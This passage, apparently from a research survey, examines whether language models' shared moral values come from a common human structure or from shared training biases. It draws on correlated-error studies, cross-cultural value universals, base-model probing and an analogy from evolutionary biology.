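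For any two features with equal spread and a correlation of $\rho$, the utilities of two models correlate at

$$r = \frac{w_1v_1 + w_2v_2 + \rho\,(w_1v_2 + w_2v_1)}{\sqrt{(w_1^2 + w_2^2 + 2\rho w_1w_2)(v_1^2 + v_2^2 + 2\rho v_1v_2)}}$$

where $w_1$ and $w_2$ are one model's weights and $v_1$ and $v_2$ are the other's. Even models with opposed values can look similar by this measure. Mongin (2015), in *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle*, describes a poor country that could have a bridge to a richer neighbour. Everyone knows that the bridge would end the traditional way of life and make life more convenient for the poor. The "cynics" want to be rid of the traditions but would rather the poor stayed as they are, while the "sentimentalists" want the convenience and would miss the traditions. If the cynics give the two effects weights of 3 and −1, and the sentimentalists −1 and 3, both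 groups value the bridge at 2 and support it. Mongin calls this spurious unanimity. By the formula, two models with these weights would correlate at 0.38 on outcomes where the features correlate at 0.8, and at −0.6 where the features are independent.

Differences in belief can also cancel out differences in values. *Utilitarian Aggregation of Beliefs and Tastes* (Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler, 2004) gives the example of two gentlemen about to fight a duel. Each assigns a utility of 1 to winning, 0 to calling it off and −5 to dying, so he prefers to fight only if he thinks his chance of winning exceeds five in six. If each puts his own chance at 85 per cent, his expected utility is 0.1 and both prefer to fight, although they want opposite results. If both thought the odds were even, each would have an expected utility of −2 and prefer to call off the duel.

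Models with the same values can also disagree because they hold different beliefs about the facts. Two models that care only about employment will disagree about a minimum wage if only one of them thinks it would destroy jobs, so a low correlation between models' answers doesn't prove that their values differ.

Beliefs could also explain the finding that models' utilities converge as models become more capable. More capable models have more accurate beliefs, which makes their beliefs more alike. If they care about some of the same features, their utilities will also become more alike, even if no model changes how much weight it gives each feature.

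### Designs that hold the facts fixed

Mazeika and colleagues told models that the two options were observations about the world and asked which "implied state of the world" they preferred. Each model therefore had to infer the consequences itself. Their other results suggest that large models do this. For example, the utility these models gave to a Democrat winning the presidency in 2028 was close to the average utility of the possible Democratic winners, weighted by how likely each was. Two models could value every candidate identically and still give that outcome different utilities if they expected different nominees.

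Researchers can reduce this problem by stating the consequences in the question. *The Assistant's Ideal Self* (2026) does so in a limited way. It asks models to choose which of two qualities to improve, drawn from a list of 32 that includes moral qualities and ones related to self-esteem. In one version of the question, the choice doesn't affect other qualities, and in another, it reduces the quality not chosen. Both versions specify one consequence, but a model could still expect honesty, for instance, to bring further benefits.

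In *Who Gets the Kidney?*, Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues (2025) described two patients to AI models and asked which should receive the only available kidney. In one experiment, each patient was 30 or 70 years old, had one alcoholic drink a month or five a day, and was either otherwise healthy or in remission from skin cancer. The models compared all 28 pairs of the eight possible patients. Because every combination appears, age isn't correlated with drinking or health, so a preference for younger patients can't be mistaken for a preference for people who drink less.

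All the models agreed with a sample of 289 people about the top two and bottom two patients. But people generally put age before drinking, while many models did the opposite. Both DeepSeek models always chose the younger patient, whereas Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B always chose the lighter drinker. Nearly all the models prefer the younger patient and the lighter drinker when everything else is equal, but they differ sharply in how they weigh age against drinking.

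A correlation between rankings largely misses that difference. Suppose one model ranks the eight patients by age, then drinking, then health, and another ranks them by drinking, then age, then health. Their rankings correlate at 0.81, even though the features are independent, because both models weight every feature in the same direction. Exchange rates show the difference better. If we write the rankings as weighted sums, age counts for twice as much as drinking in one model and half as much in the other.

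Researchers can estimate exchange rates by varying several attributes independently and measuring how much each one changes a model's choices, a method political scientists call a conjoint experiment. *Multi-dimensional Bias in Modeling Multi-dimensional Preferences* (2026) explains that the usual measure is the average effect of changing one attribute while the others keep the same distribution. If one attribute is a price, the ratio of another attribute's effect to the price's effect gives the amount a model would pay for that attribute. *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?* (2026) estimates such amounts, but the order of the options influenced every model, and in smaller models this influence was too strong for the researchers to fit the choices at all.

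*Is LLM's Moral Decision Compositional?* (2026) applies the same idea to morality by crossing four intensities of one moral concern with four of another. In one comparison, a unit of loyalty had about the same effect as 1.57 units of care. This rate depends on the examples researchers choose to represent each unit, so models' rates are comparable only if all the models saw the same examples.

Even a carefully stated attribute may prompt factual assumptions. A model might favour the lighter drinker because it treats heavy drinking as a moral fault, or because it predicts that the kidney would last longer in that patient. Dickerson and colleagues also used scenarios that state the expected years of life gained, which removes part of this ambiguity.

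When researchers can't state every consequence of a choice, they can ask about beliefs separately. Beliefs are hard to infer from choices alone because expected utility multiplies probability by value. A 20 per cent chance of something worth 50 and a 10 per cent chance of something worth 100 both have an expected utility of 10. *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization* (2026) shows that choices under uncertainty therefore contain little information for separating beliefs from values. Repeated games have a similar problem. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that the value of a move depends on what the player expects its partner to do, so a player could make a generous move out of kindness or because it expects the partner to return the favour.

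A model's reported beliefs may not be the ones that guide its choices. *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (Yamin, Tang and colleagues, 2026) tested this by asking models for the probability that a patient had a disease and, in a separate conversation, what to do about the same patient. If a model gives many patients a 30 per cent probability, and the ones it decides to treat turn out to be ill more often than the rest, it was using information that its stated probability left out. Researchers can run this test without knowing what the model values. Yamin and colleagues found such discrepancies, but they were small for the strongest models, which suggests that asking capable models about their beliefs is reasonably informative.

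The best-known evidence that models share values comes from studies with few of these safeguards. The Swiss election questionnaire includes a question about a minimum wage but doesn't specify its effect on employment. The Reddit dilemmas link each reply to a value but don't specify how the other people would react. The choices between tasks depend less on factual assumptions, because the model sees the tasks and has to do the one it picks. Mazeika and colleagues calculate exchange rates, and they compare the wellbeing of different individuals using health-adjusted years of life, which fixes how much wellbeing is at stake. But their evidence for convergence comes from utilities for whole outcomes, so it can't show how much of the convergence is about values rather than facts.

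### Shared errors on factual questions

Factual questions can reveal a common influence on two models in a way that questions about values can't. If two models say that water boils at a lower temperature on a mountain, the truth of that answer is enough to explain why they agree. But if they give the same wrong answer to another question when several wrong answers are available, the truth can't explain the match.

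*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) used two public collections of multiple-choice answers to measure how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both were wrong. In Helm, which has 71 models and three wrong options per question, pairs matched 60 per cent of the time, compared with a third if they had picked at random among the wrong options. In the collection from the company Hugging Face, which has 349 models, pairs matched 42 per cent of the time, compared with 13 per cent by chance.

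More accurate models shared more errors, even when they came from different companies. On Helm, a pair's rate of matching errors was about 2 percentage points higher if the models had the same developer, and about 13 points higher if both were one standard deviation more accurate than average. On the Hugging Face questions, the increases were about 7 and 5 points, respectively. Models' utilities also become more alike as the models improve.

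Some of these matches may have an innocent explanation. People who write exams try to make wrong options tempting, and Kim and colleagues acknowledge that some wrong answers may be closer to correct, so better models would prefer them. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, corrected for this with 38 models and ten sets of questions. For each pair, they used the other 36 models to estimate how strongly each wrong answer attracts models in general. They then calculated

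$$\kappa = \frac{\text{observed} - \text{expected}}{1 - \text{expected}}$$

where "observed" is how often both models gave the same wrong answer, out of the cases in which at least one was wrong. A pair that should match in 20 per cent of these cases but matches in 32 per cent would have a $\kappa$ of 0.15.

The average $\kappa$ was about 0.14. It was 0.167 for pairs whose writing had the most structure in common, measured by how well a compression program could shorten their texts together, and 0.086 for pairs with the least. $\kappa$ may understate shared bias, because the correction subtracts anything that draws all 38 models to an answer, including a bias they all learned from the same data. It may also overstate shared bias, because the correction uses each model's overall error rate and models tend to fail on the same hard questions.

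Shared errors also appear outside general knowledge tests. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that answered a question incorrectly chose the same wrong option 87 per cent of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3 per cent of questions, compared with 90.5 per cent for the best single model. At least one model was right on 98.4 per cent. If moral errors exist and models share them to a similar extent, polling many models on a moral question would do little to correct those errors.

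*Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) found that different models' errors on rough numerical estimates correlated at 0.591. At that level, 30 estimates from different models are worth about as much as 1.65 independent ones. Models from the same family weren't clearly more alike than others. The study lists similar training text, question wording and mistakes in the answer key as possible causes. An audit found possible mistakes in 5.5 per cent of the answers, but removing them made little difference.

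Shared errors in forecasts need more cautious interpretation because they can arise without shared bias. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini correlated at 0.77 on average over 568 questions about future events, while the study gives a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. But when an unlikely event happens, every well-informed forecaster errs in the same direction, so forecasters with the same good evidence would share many errors without sharing any bias.

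The direction of shared errors can hint at their cause. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found that all nine models on its panel gave the wrong verdict on 51 of 1,000 items. Independent errors would produce fewer than one such case. In about half of those cases, the models saw a contradiction where the answer key had none. *The Digital Afterlife of Empires* (2026) asked four models yes-or-no questions about the world's writing systems, and all four were wrong on 172 of 3,000. Independent models with equal error rates would fail together that often only if each were wrong nearly half the time. The study sorts the errors by whether the models credited a script with a feature it lacks or overlooked one it has, which could show whether they treat unfamiliar scripts like familiar ones.

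A shared error rules out truth as the reason for agreement, but it doesn't always support the shared bias account. A mistake found in all large bodies of human writing, perhaps the belief that heavy objects fall faster than light ones, would count as shared structure. Errors about Colombian law are more likely to depend on which texts the developers happened to collect.

### Substitutes for an answer key

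This test doesn't work for values because there are no agreed correct answers. If two models both rank liberty above equality, we can't call that a shared error without first settling whether the question has a correct answer and, if it does, whether liberty matters more.

One substitute is the judgment of most people. Dickerson and colleagues found that when the kidney scenarios involved trade-offs that divide people, most models often favoured the patient most people rejected. The models gave more weight to years of life gained and to how much patients would work after the transplant, while people cared more about time on the waiting list and obesity. A model that simply reproduced these people's majority view wouldn't do this, so something else, such as similar post-training, must explain why the models depart from it together. But a majority can be wrong, and these participants came mostly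 from rich Western countries, so people elsewhere might agree with the models.

Consistency is another possible standard, since nobody thinks the order of two options should decide a moral question. If several models favour whichever option comes first, they share a mistake that we can recognise without knowing which option is better. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) found that its models rarely contradicted themselves about financial risk and return, but this didn't guarantee that they ignored irrelevant features of the question. Checking for consistency also can't catch a bias that a model applies consistently, such as giving less weight to people from countries that produce little of the web's content.

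Researchers can also look for places where moral judgments distort answers to questions that have known correct answers. *Value Entanglement* (2026) used 17 actions, ranging from very immoral to very moral, to write 68 sentences whose grammatical quality varied independently of their morality. A model that rates a sentence's grammar more highly because the action it describes is kind has made a mistake by any standard. A similar set of sentences used prices, with actual retail prices as the correct answers. The study found that some models mix up different kinds of good in this way. If models from different developers made the same mistake to the same degree, that would be good evidence of a common influence on how they represent values, but not evidence that the values themselves are wrong.

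### The same verdict for different reasons

Asking models to explain their judgments is a more direct way to find out whether they agree for the same reasons. *Agreement Is Not Alignment* (Machidon, Centa Strahovnik and colleagues, 2026) had people and models judge 500 short moral cases and, in three of the five types of case, select their reasons from a fixed list. In one case, someone asks, "Aren't you supposed to pay with cash at the toll booth?" and the driver replies that he doesn't have to because he stole the car. Everyone rejected the excuse. Two of the three people who judged the case called it irrelevant to the duty to pay, while all the models reacted to the theft and called the excuse morally wrong.

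Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and ChatGPT 5.2 matched the majority human verdict in 88 to 89 per cent of cases. Their grounds matched much less often. Where respondents could tick several moral principles, Machidon and colleagues divided the number that two respondents both ticked by the number that either ticked. If one ticks harm and promise-keeping and the other ticks harm and respect, the overlap is one in three, or 0.33. The average results, together with rates of matching on questions that allowed only one answer, were:

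| Grounds | Between people | Between the three leading models | Between people and models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Principles in everyday cases | 0.42 | 0.69 | 0.35 |
| Principles in cases about duties | 0.27 | 0.48 | 0.24 |
| What is wrong with an excuse | 0.63 | 0.77 | 0.54 |
| Why someone deserves something | 0.73 | 0.76 | 0.65 |

People often chose different grounds from one another, so most of the low overlap between people and models isn't specific to models. The two groups differ most clearly in which grounds they favour. In cases about duties, people chose promise-keeping most often, while models chose it much less and relied more on harm, respect and justice. The people were only five annotators with a broadly Central European background, so another group might have favoured other principles.

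The overlap between models is more important for explaining why their values are similar. The three leading models chose the same principles as one another considerably more often than people did, so their agreement extends beyond verdicts. But they may have learned a common way of justifying verdicts during post-training, and the reasons a model gives may not be why it reached its verdict. Machidon and colleagues treat the reasons only as something the models express.

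Wu and Dreher (2026), in *Human-like moral judgments conceal divergent motive attributions in large language models*, found differences in both beliefs and weights. Five models and two groups of people judged a doctor who learns of fraudulent billing and either stays silent or reports it to the hospital, a regulator or a newspaper. In one comparison, the models' average ratings of the doctor's character across these four versions correlated with people's at 0.90 to 0.95. (Four averages are very few, and one model with a correlation of 0.92 rated silence and going to the newspaper almost equally.)

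The models and people held different beliefs about the doctor's motives. On a six-point scale, reporting the fraud didn't change how much people thought the doctor wanted to help others, but it raised every model's rating, by between 0.65 points (Llama 3.1 8B) and 3.52 points (gpt-oss-120b). People also saw more hostility in a doctor who reported the fraud, while the models' ratings of hostility changed little and in different directions. The models and people also seemed to give hostility different weight when judging the doctor's character. People who saw more hostility rated the doctor's character lower, and this link was weaker in four of the five models. However, many of the models' ratings were at or near the top of the scale, which can make such a link look weaker than it is.

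## Values common to all human societies

The shared structure account depends on there being values that any large, varied body of human writing would contain. The best candidates are value universals, which are values or moral rules found in all or nearly all human societies studied. If people everywhere praise parents who look after their children, a model should learn to praise them too, whichever texts its developers collect. Several research teams have tried to list these universals, and their lists differ.

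### Ten values in a circle

Schwartz's ten values, which Huang and colleagues used to score models' advice, form a circle: universalism (concern for all people and nature), self-direction (independence), stimulation, hedonism, achievement, power, security, conformity, tradition and benevolence (care for those close to us). Neighbouring values tend to support each other, and opposite ones tend to conflict. For example, according to the European Social Survey (2023), going to church may promote tradition, conformity, security and benevolence but work against hedonism, self-direction and stimulation. *Relations between higher order basic values* notes that the circle holds up well across cultures, but that researchers have given little attention to how the correlations between particular values vary by country.

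People can share this circular structure of values and still have opposite priorities. But Schwartz and Bardi (2001), in *Value Hierarchies across Cultures*, found that the average priorities of different societies are similar. They compared representative or nearly representative samples from 13 countries with schoolteachers from 56 and students from 54. Benevolence, self-direction and universalism consistently ranked highest, and power, tradition and stimulation lowest. The rankings of 83 per cent of the samples correlated at 0.80 or more with the overall order. Individuals still differ substantially in their priorities, according to *An Overview of the Schwartz Theory of Basic Values* (2012), which draws on findings from 82 countries.

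A correlation of 0.80 leaves room for real disagreement. If two societies ranked ten values identically except that the first and fifth were swapped, their rankings would still correlate at 0.81. The number ten is also partly a convention, because the theory treats values as a circular continuum. *Refining the theory of basic individual values* divides the same circle into 19 values.

On Huang and colleagues' questionnaire, models rank the values in much the same order as people in most countries do, as the shared-structure explanation predicts. However, most national averages follow nearly this order, so a model that had learned only American priorities would probably produce it too.

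### Moral foundations

Moral Foundations Theory, developed by Jonathan Haidt and other psychologists, proposes five universal moral concerns: care, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity, also called sanctity (Kara-Yakoubian, 2024, *Decoding morality across cultures*). According to the theory, people can weigh these concerns differently. In 2009, Haidt and two colleagues reported that American liberals put care and fairness well above the others, while conservatives valued all five more equally.

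Researchers disagree about how many moral foundations there are. *Separate and unequal* (2026) lists six, because the theory now divides fairness into treating people equally and rewarding them in proportion to what they contribute. Other versions add liberty. The psychologists Chelsea Schein and Kurt Gray argue that moral judgments mostly depend on a single concern, perceived harm.

Questionnaires can't easily settle which values all societies share, because the answers depend on which questions researchers thought to ask. For *Morality Beyond the WEIRD*, researchers wrote questions about six moral foundations and examined how the answers of 840 people in the United States and India grouped together, so the study could not have detected a concern that none of the questions covered. (WEIRD stands for Western, educated, industrialized, rich and democratic, which describes most participants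 in psychology experiments.)

### Seven rules of cooperation

In *Is It Good to Cooperate?*, Curry, Mullins and Whitehouse (2019) use game theory to argue that morality is a collection of solutions to problems that arise whenever people live together. They therefore predict that every society will approve of seven kinds of behaviour. They criticise Moral Foundations Theory for leaving out family, reciprocity, bravery and property, and for including purity, which they say has no clear connection to cooperation.

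To test their theory, they used an archive of ethnographies, which are detailed descriptions of societies by researchers who have lived in them. They chose 60 societies from six regions, each with at least 1,200 pages of reliable material. They extracted 3,460 paragraphs about ethics from this material and recorded whether each one presented any of the seven behaviours as good or bad.

| Behaviour | Problem it solves | Societies with evidence of approval (of 60) |
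|---|---|---|
| Helping family | Sharing resources among relatives | 47 |
| Helping one's group | Coordinating for mutual benefit | 44 |
| Returning favours and injuries | Stopping people from taking without giving | 43 |
| Bravery | Settling contests by showing strength | 32 |
| Respecting superiors | Settling contests by giving way | 35 |
| Dividing disputed goods fairly | Bargaining over something divisible | 9 |
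| Respecting property | Letting the first possessor keep it | 54 |

In 961 of 962 observations, the paragraph presented the behaviour as good. The exception concerned the Chuuk of the Pacific, who admired open theft because it showed dominance, although seven other paragraphs recorded that they approved of respecting property.

No society condemned any of the seven, but none was found in every society. Missing records probably explain many of the gaps, because societies with more paragraphs also had more of the rules ($r = 0.43$). The figure for fairness is low partly because Curry and Mullins coded it strictly. An independent coder who didn't know the hypothesis saw fairness in 148 paragraphs where they saw none, largely because that coder counted sharing in general as fairness.

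Other coding choices made approval easier to find. For example, a mere mention of "property rights" counted as evidence that people thought respecting property was good. The categories are also broad. Societies differed considerably over who could own what, and some allowed slavery. A model can learn little about which property claims to respect from a rule that covers owning both tools and slaves.

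*Moral universals* (Alfano, Cheong and Curry, 2024) extended the study to 256 societies by counting words associated with each rule. Region accounted for less than 6 per cent of the variation in how often any set of words appeared. But word counts overestimate how often a value appears. For family values, they flagged 579 paragraphs in a set where human coders had found 138. The team also found apparent exceptions. The !Kung of southern Africa attach no value to fighting and admire healers instead, and the Pashtun encourage children to steal from other houses as a sign of self-reliance.

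Alfano and colleagues think that in such cases one cooperative rule outweighs another. The theory allows for this because it predicts that people will condemn cooperation that gets in the way of some larger cooperation, as when thieves loyally work together to rob a bank. This makes the theory hard to refute. In a comment published with the 2019 study, the psychologist Paul Bloom wrote that he wasn't sure what would count against it.

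Bloom and other commentators also argued that the list is too short, since people everywhere care about sexual behaviour and what happens to the dead. Kristopher Smith and Robert Kurzban pointed to the Indian prohibition on killing cows and to bans on selling kidneys, which prevent exchanges that would benefit both sides. Curry and colleagues replied that people moralise disgust only when it helps with a problem of cooperation, such as the infection risk from corpses. These objections matter less for the shared structure account than for the theory itself, because the seven rules could be universal even if they are only part of morality.

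### A shared list or a shared ranking

Societies can agree that family and honesty are both good and still disagree about what to do when the two conflict. The philosopher David Wong gives the example of a man who steals a sheep. Confucius held that the man's son should not report him, while the later Confucian Xunzi held that a son should follow righteousness rather than his father. Curry and colleagues had the impression that priorities also varied among the 60 societies they studied. Family seemed to come sometimes before the group and sometimes after it, and the duty of revenge seemed overwhelming in some places but gave way to group harmony in others. They couldn't measure these priorities because they recorded only whether a value was present.

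Suppose a utility is a weighted sum of an outcome's features. If all societies share a list of values, each weight is positive in every society. They also share a ranking of those values only if the relative sizes of the weights match. Most tests of language models force a choice between two good things or two bad ones, so the answers depend on those relative sizes. A universal list of values therefore can't explain why models make the same trade-offs.

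*The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018) measured such trade-offs. Visitors to a website saw a self-driving car about to crash and chose whom it should spare, for example three elderly pedestrians or a family of three inside the car. The scenarios varied nine factors, including the number of lives and each person's age, sex, fitness and social status. The site collected 39.61 million decisions from 233 countries and territories.

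Worldwide, people strongly preferred to spare humans over animals, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old. They were 49 percentage points more likely to spare young characters than old ones. Among the 492,921 people who answered questions about themselves, no group defined by age, education, sex, income, politics or religion reversed a preference.

The strength of these preferences varied between countries, however. The 130 countries with at least 100 respondents formed three clusters, which Awad and colleagues call Western, Eastern and Southern. The preference for the young was much weaker in the Eastern cluster, which includes Japan, Indonesia and Saudi Arabia, and stronger in the Southern cluster, which includes Latin America. The Southern countries also had a weaker preference for humans over pets and a stronger preference for women. People in countries with more economic inequality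 favoured high-status characters more strongly.

The study therefore supports the view that societies share a list of values and, for a few large differences such as many lives against few, rank them in much the same way. But its participants chose to visit a website, so they probably resemble people who write online more than they resemble humanity as a whole. The study may therefore overstate how much people everywhere agree.

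### Whether models agree only where people do

If models inherited their values from human universals, their answers should agree on questions that nearly all people answer alike and vary on questions that divide people. The variation could be within one model's answers or between different models.

*The Pluralistic Moral Gap* (Russo, Nozza and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 1,618 dilemmas from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly. One parent of two asks whether it is acceptable not to pay for a brother's graduate school. For each dilemma, the researchers collected as many verdicts from a model as people had given. They compared how often people and the model judged the behaviour acceptable.

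The ten models matched people well when more than 90 per cent of people agreed. On the most divisive dilemmas, the average gap between the share of people giving a verdict and the share of model answers giving it rose to about 34 percentage points for OpenAI's models. If people had split evenly, a gap of that size would mean that a model gave its more common verdict about 84 per cent of the time.

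The models mostly took the same side on dilemmas that divided people. If they had taken different sides, pooling the answers of all ten should have brought the gap close to zero, but it fell only to about 0.30, which corresponds to an 80–20 split. However, the people had read the original posts, while the models read versions rewritten by GPT-4o-mini. Readers understood the main facts equally well from either version, but the rewriting could still have made one side more sympathetic.

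Shared bias explains the models' agreement on divisive dilemmas better than inheritance does, unless the same side has a slight lead in every model's training text. Inheritance could explain the agreement if models exaggerate majorities. A model that always gave the most common answer in its training text would choose the same side every time, even if the text were divided 55–45. But a narrow majority in one body of text could easily be a minority in another that is just as large and varied, so models trained on different texts could still disagree.

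The models also justified their verdicts with fewer values than people did. The models' ten most frequently mentioned values made up 81.6 per cent of their mentions, compared with 35.2 per cent for people's top ten. Nine values appeared in both top tens, so the models used common human values but relied on them far more heavily. Autonomy alone accounted for 22.3 per cent of the models' mentions and 5.5 per cent of people's. Some of this gap is unsurprising, since many people wrote the human explanations and only ten models wrote the others.

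*Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models* (Kirgis, 2025) compares how 21 models from six companies and a representative sample of Americans rated the wrongness of 116 short scenes on a scale from 0 to 4. The scenes include a student copying a classmate's exam answers (fairness) and an employee joking with competitors about how badly his company did last year (loyalty).

The models ranked the foundations roughly as Americans did. But on average they were harsher than Americans on violations of care, fairness and liberty, and more lenient on violations of loyalty, authority and sanctity. The gap was widest for loyalty. *The Convergent Ethics of AI?* (Coleman, Neuman and colleagues, 2025) likewise found that all six models tested put care and fairness first and gave less weight to loyalty, authority and sanctity.

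Averaging Americans' opinions wouldn't produce this pattern. Averaging all of humanity's probably wouldn't either, because people in many societies seem to care more about loyalty and authority than Americans do. Kirgis had no data from other countries to check this.

Models from the same company tended to cluster, and OpenAI's gave especially low ratings to disloyalty. For almost every company, larger and more capable models were further from the American average than smaller and older ones. If models simply inherited human values, we would expect more capable models to reproduce them more accurately. Kirgis suggests that loyalty often conflicts with honesty, which developers deliberately reward in post-training, but his data can't show at which stage of training the differences arose.

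Alternatively, capable models may reason from common human values to conclusions that most people haven't reached, such as concern for a wider range of beings. That would count as shared structure if models trained on any rich body of text did the same. It would not explain why models from different companies differ. Larger models are also usually newer, so changes in post-training could have caused the trend.

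### Moral judgments before post-training

Base models provide a cleaner test of what comes from human text. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* examined seven base models from American, French and Chinese companies, along with their post-trained versions. For each moral foundation, the researchers averaged the model's internal vectors for about 200 scenes in which someone violates it, then subtracted the average for contrasting scenes, some of which broke only social conventions. The resulting vector should point towards that foundation, such as care.

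They then tested whether Reddit posts that people had labelled as being about care scored higher along that direction than other posts. The test succeeded for all five foundations in all seven base models. The threshold was low, because a labelled post only had to outscore an unlabelled one slightly more than 55 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent by chance. Authority was generally the easiest foundation to detect and loyalty the hardest.

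The categories existed before post-training, which changed their directions differently in each model family. It made care more distinct in the smaller Llama model and sanctity more distinct in Mistral, but made all five foundations less distinct in the smallest Qwen model.

The result shows that base models learn distinctions that people draw, but not which side the models favour when loyalty conflicts with fairness. The researchers also take the separate directions as support for several moral foundations rather than a single concern with harm. However, they found the five directions they looked for, and the same method might also have found Curry and colleagues' seven rules, or a distinction between rural and urban wrongdoing.

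Alizadeh, Gilardi and Samei (2026), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models*, came closer to measuring judgments. They gave four base models about 2,000 claims such as "It's polite to quit a job with no notice", without saying which were true. An algorithm then searched for the set of true and false labels that let the model best predict each label from all the others.

The labels matched human judgments at least 81 per cent of the time in every model. Asking the base models directly was much less accurate, and the smaller Llama did barely better than chance. On a second dataset, ETHICS, the method raised the same model's accuracy on everyday morality from 65 to 86 per cent, but its accuracy at choosing the more pleasant of two situations rose only from 52 to 60 per cent.

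This is good evidence that models can learn a coherent set of moral judgments before anyone trains them as assistants, but it doesn't show that those judgments are universal. The people who wrote and labelled the ETHICS examples were English speakers in the United States, Canada and Britain, and the dataset excludes cases on which they disagreed. A model that had learned North American customs would do well on it, and some of those customs, such as giving notice before leaving a job, are not rules in every society. Because the test excludes divisive cases, it also can't show whether base models' judgments differ on the questions that divide people. And the most coherent labels could describe what people online approve of, which a model can predict without having the same values.

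### Reading universals off a corpus

Some societies write far more than others, and *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* cites evidence that corpora consisting mainly of English text push models towards Western values. As a simple model, suppose that a language model's weight for value $k$ is the average of the weights that different societies give it:

$$\bar{w}_k = \sum_s p_s\, w_{sk}$$

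Here $p_s$ is society $s$'s share of the text and $w_{sk}$ is the weight it gives value $k$. Suppose two societies both give caring for children a weight of 3, but the first gives loyalty a weight of 1 and the second gives it a weight of 3. Caring for children has a weight of 3 in any mixture of their writing. Loyalty has a weight of 2 if each society writes half the text, but only 1.2 if the first writes 90 per cent of it.

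Uneven coverage therefore shouldn't stop models from learning true universals, at least those that people write about. But a value held mainly by the societies that write most can look just as firmly established in the text. No one could tell such a value from a true universal using only the corpus, or only the fact that several models trained on it agree.

Text can also omit universal values. People rarely write down what nobody disputes, and models learn about societies that write little mainly through outsiders' accounts. Half of Curry and colleagues' sources date from 1967 or earlier. *Gods are watching and so what?* warns that databases coded from ethnographies suffer from missing data, unrepresentative samples and outdated categories. *Using AI to identify moral categories in ancient taboo lists* questions whether current theories cover the full range of moral concerns in non-Western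 societies. The lists of universals may therefore share some of the gaps in the models' training text. Researchers need evidence from outside that text, such as interviews in societies that publish little and rarely appear online, to find out whether a value that models share is universal.

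## Shared ancestry and independent convergence

When two species share a trait, biologists ask whether both inherited it from a common ancestor, each evolved it separately, or one acquired it from the other. The same question applies to values that models share, and the answer affects how strong their agreement is as evidence.

### How species become alike

Homology is similarity inherited from a common ancestor. For example, the bones in a bat's wing are arranged in the same way as those in a human hand. In *What is Homology?*, the National Center for Science Education attributes this to the ancestor that bats and humans share.

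Convergent evolution is similarity that arises separately in different lineages under similar pressures. Bats and birds both fly, but their last common ancestor had no wings. Because their wings evolved separately, they differ in structure. According to Memorial University's *Analogy of forelimbs*, a bird's whole forearm supports its wing, while a bat stretches skin between its fingers. Both wings contain an upper arm, a forearm and digits, because the flightless ancestor had them. They are homologous as limbs but convergent as wings, so we have to specify which feature we mean before we can say where a similarity came from.

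In lateral transfer, a trait passes between lineages other than by descent. This is rare in animals, but smelt, a small fish, probably acquired an antifreeze gene from herring. The two versions of the gene are nearly identical even in stretches that don't code for protein, which similar pressures can't easily explain. Most of smelt's closer relatives lack the gene. By contrast, Antarctic icefish and Arctic cod make almost the same antifreeze protein from unrelated stretches of DNA, which is a sign of convergence.

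A family tree helps biologists tell inherited similarities from ones that evolved separately. If the common ancestor of bats and birds had been able to fly, the ancestors of lizards, crocodiles and nearly all other mammals would each have had to lose their wings. Two separate origins are a much simpler explanation. But biologists have to build the tree from evidence other than flight, because a tree that grouped animals by whether they fly would put bats next to birds and make their wings look inherited.

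### Ancestors and pressures for models

Models can inherit values from several sources and come under several kinds of pressure:

| Source of similarity | Examples among models | Account it usually fits |
|---|---|---|
| Homology | The same pretrained weights, corpus or post-training dataset; staff who change companies; published recipes | Shared bias |
| Convergence through prediction | Separate bodies of human text that reward the same concepts and judgments | Shared structure |
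| Convergence through the market | The same benchmarks and similar customers | Shared bias |
| Lateral transfer | Distillation; training on text that other models wrote | Shared bias |

Convergence can therefore fit the shared bias account too, for instance when companies separately train their models to be inoffensive because customers prefer it.

Shared mistakes can reveal a hidden relationship between models, as functionless stretches of DNA do for smelt and herring. Kim and colleagues found that two of Meta's Llama models gave the same wrong answer on 97 per cent of the questions that both got wrong, which is unsurprising because Meta built one on a close relative of the other. But Google's text-unicorn and Palmyra X V3, from the company Writer, matched on 99.87 per cent of such questions, and Kim and colleagues knew of no public statement connecting them.

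### Whether a corpus is an ancestor or an environment

A shared corpus is the hardest case to classify because it resembles both a shared environment and a shared ancestor. A model starts with random weights, and pretraining fits them to the text, much as selection fits a species to its habitat. Two companies that train on the same corpus are therefore putting their models in the same environment, where they converge. The convergent abstraction hypothesis describes concepts that arise this way. But a corpus is also like an ancestor, because developers copy it along with its accidents, such as which forums a crawler happened to visit.

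The ten models that Huang and colleagues tested had value profiles that correlated at 0.99 or more. How strongly this agreement supports shared structure depends on whether the models' overlapping training text is more like an environment or an ancestor. If it is like an environment, the models arrived at the same priorities separately, which seems to favour shared structure. But they may all have inherited one set of priorities if the text is like an ancestor, in which case ten models are little better evidence than one.

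Human writing in general is best treated as the environment, and any particular corpus as an ancestor. Suppose two species of fish turn white in a lake with a white floor. They have converged, but a biologist would have to look at other lakes before concluding that fish turn white in lakes generally. The shared structure account is a claim about every large, varied body of human data, so models trained on the same corpus count as a single case, however many there are.

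Shared ancestry makes agreement between models weaker evidence for shared structure, but it isn't evidence against shared structure, because a corpus can pass on values that the models would have learned from any other corpus too. Models may also share only part of their ancestry, since two companies' corpora may only partly overlap.

### Galton's problem

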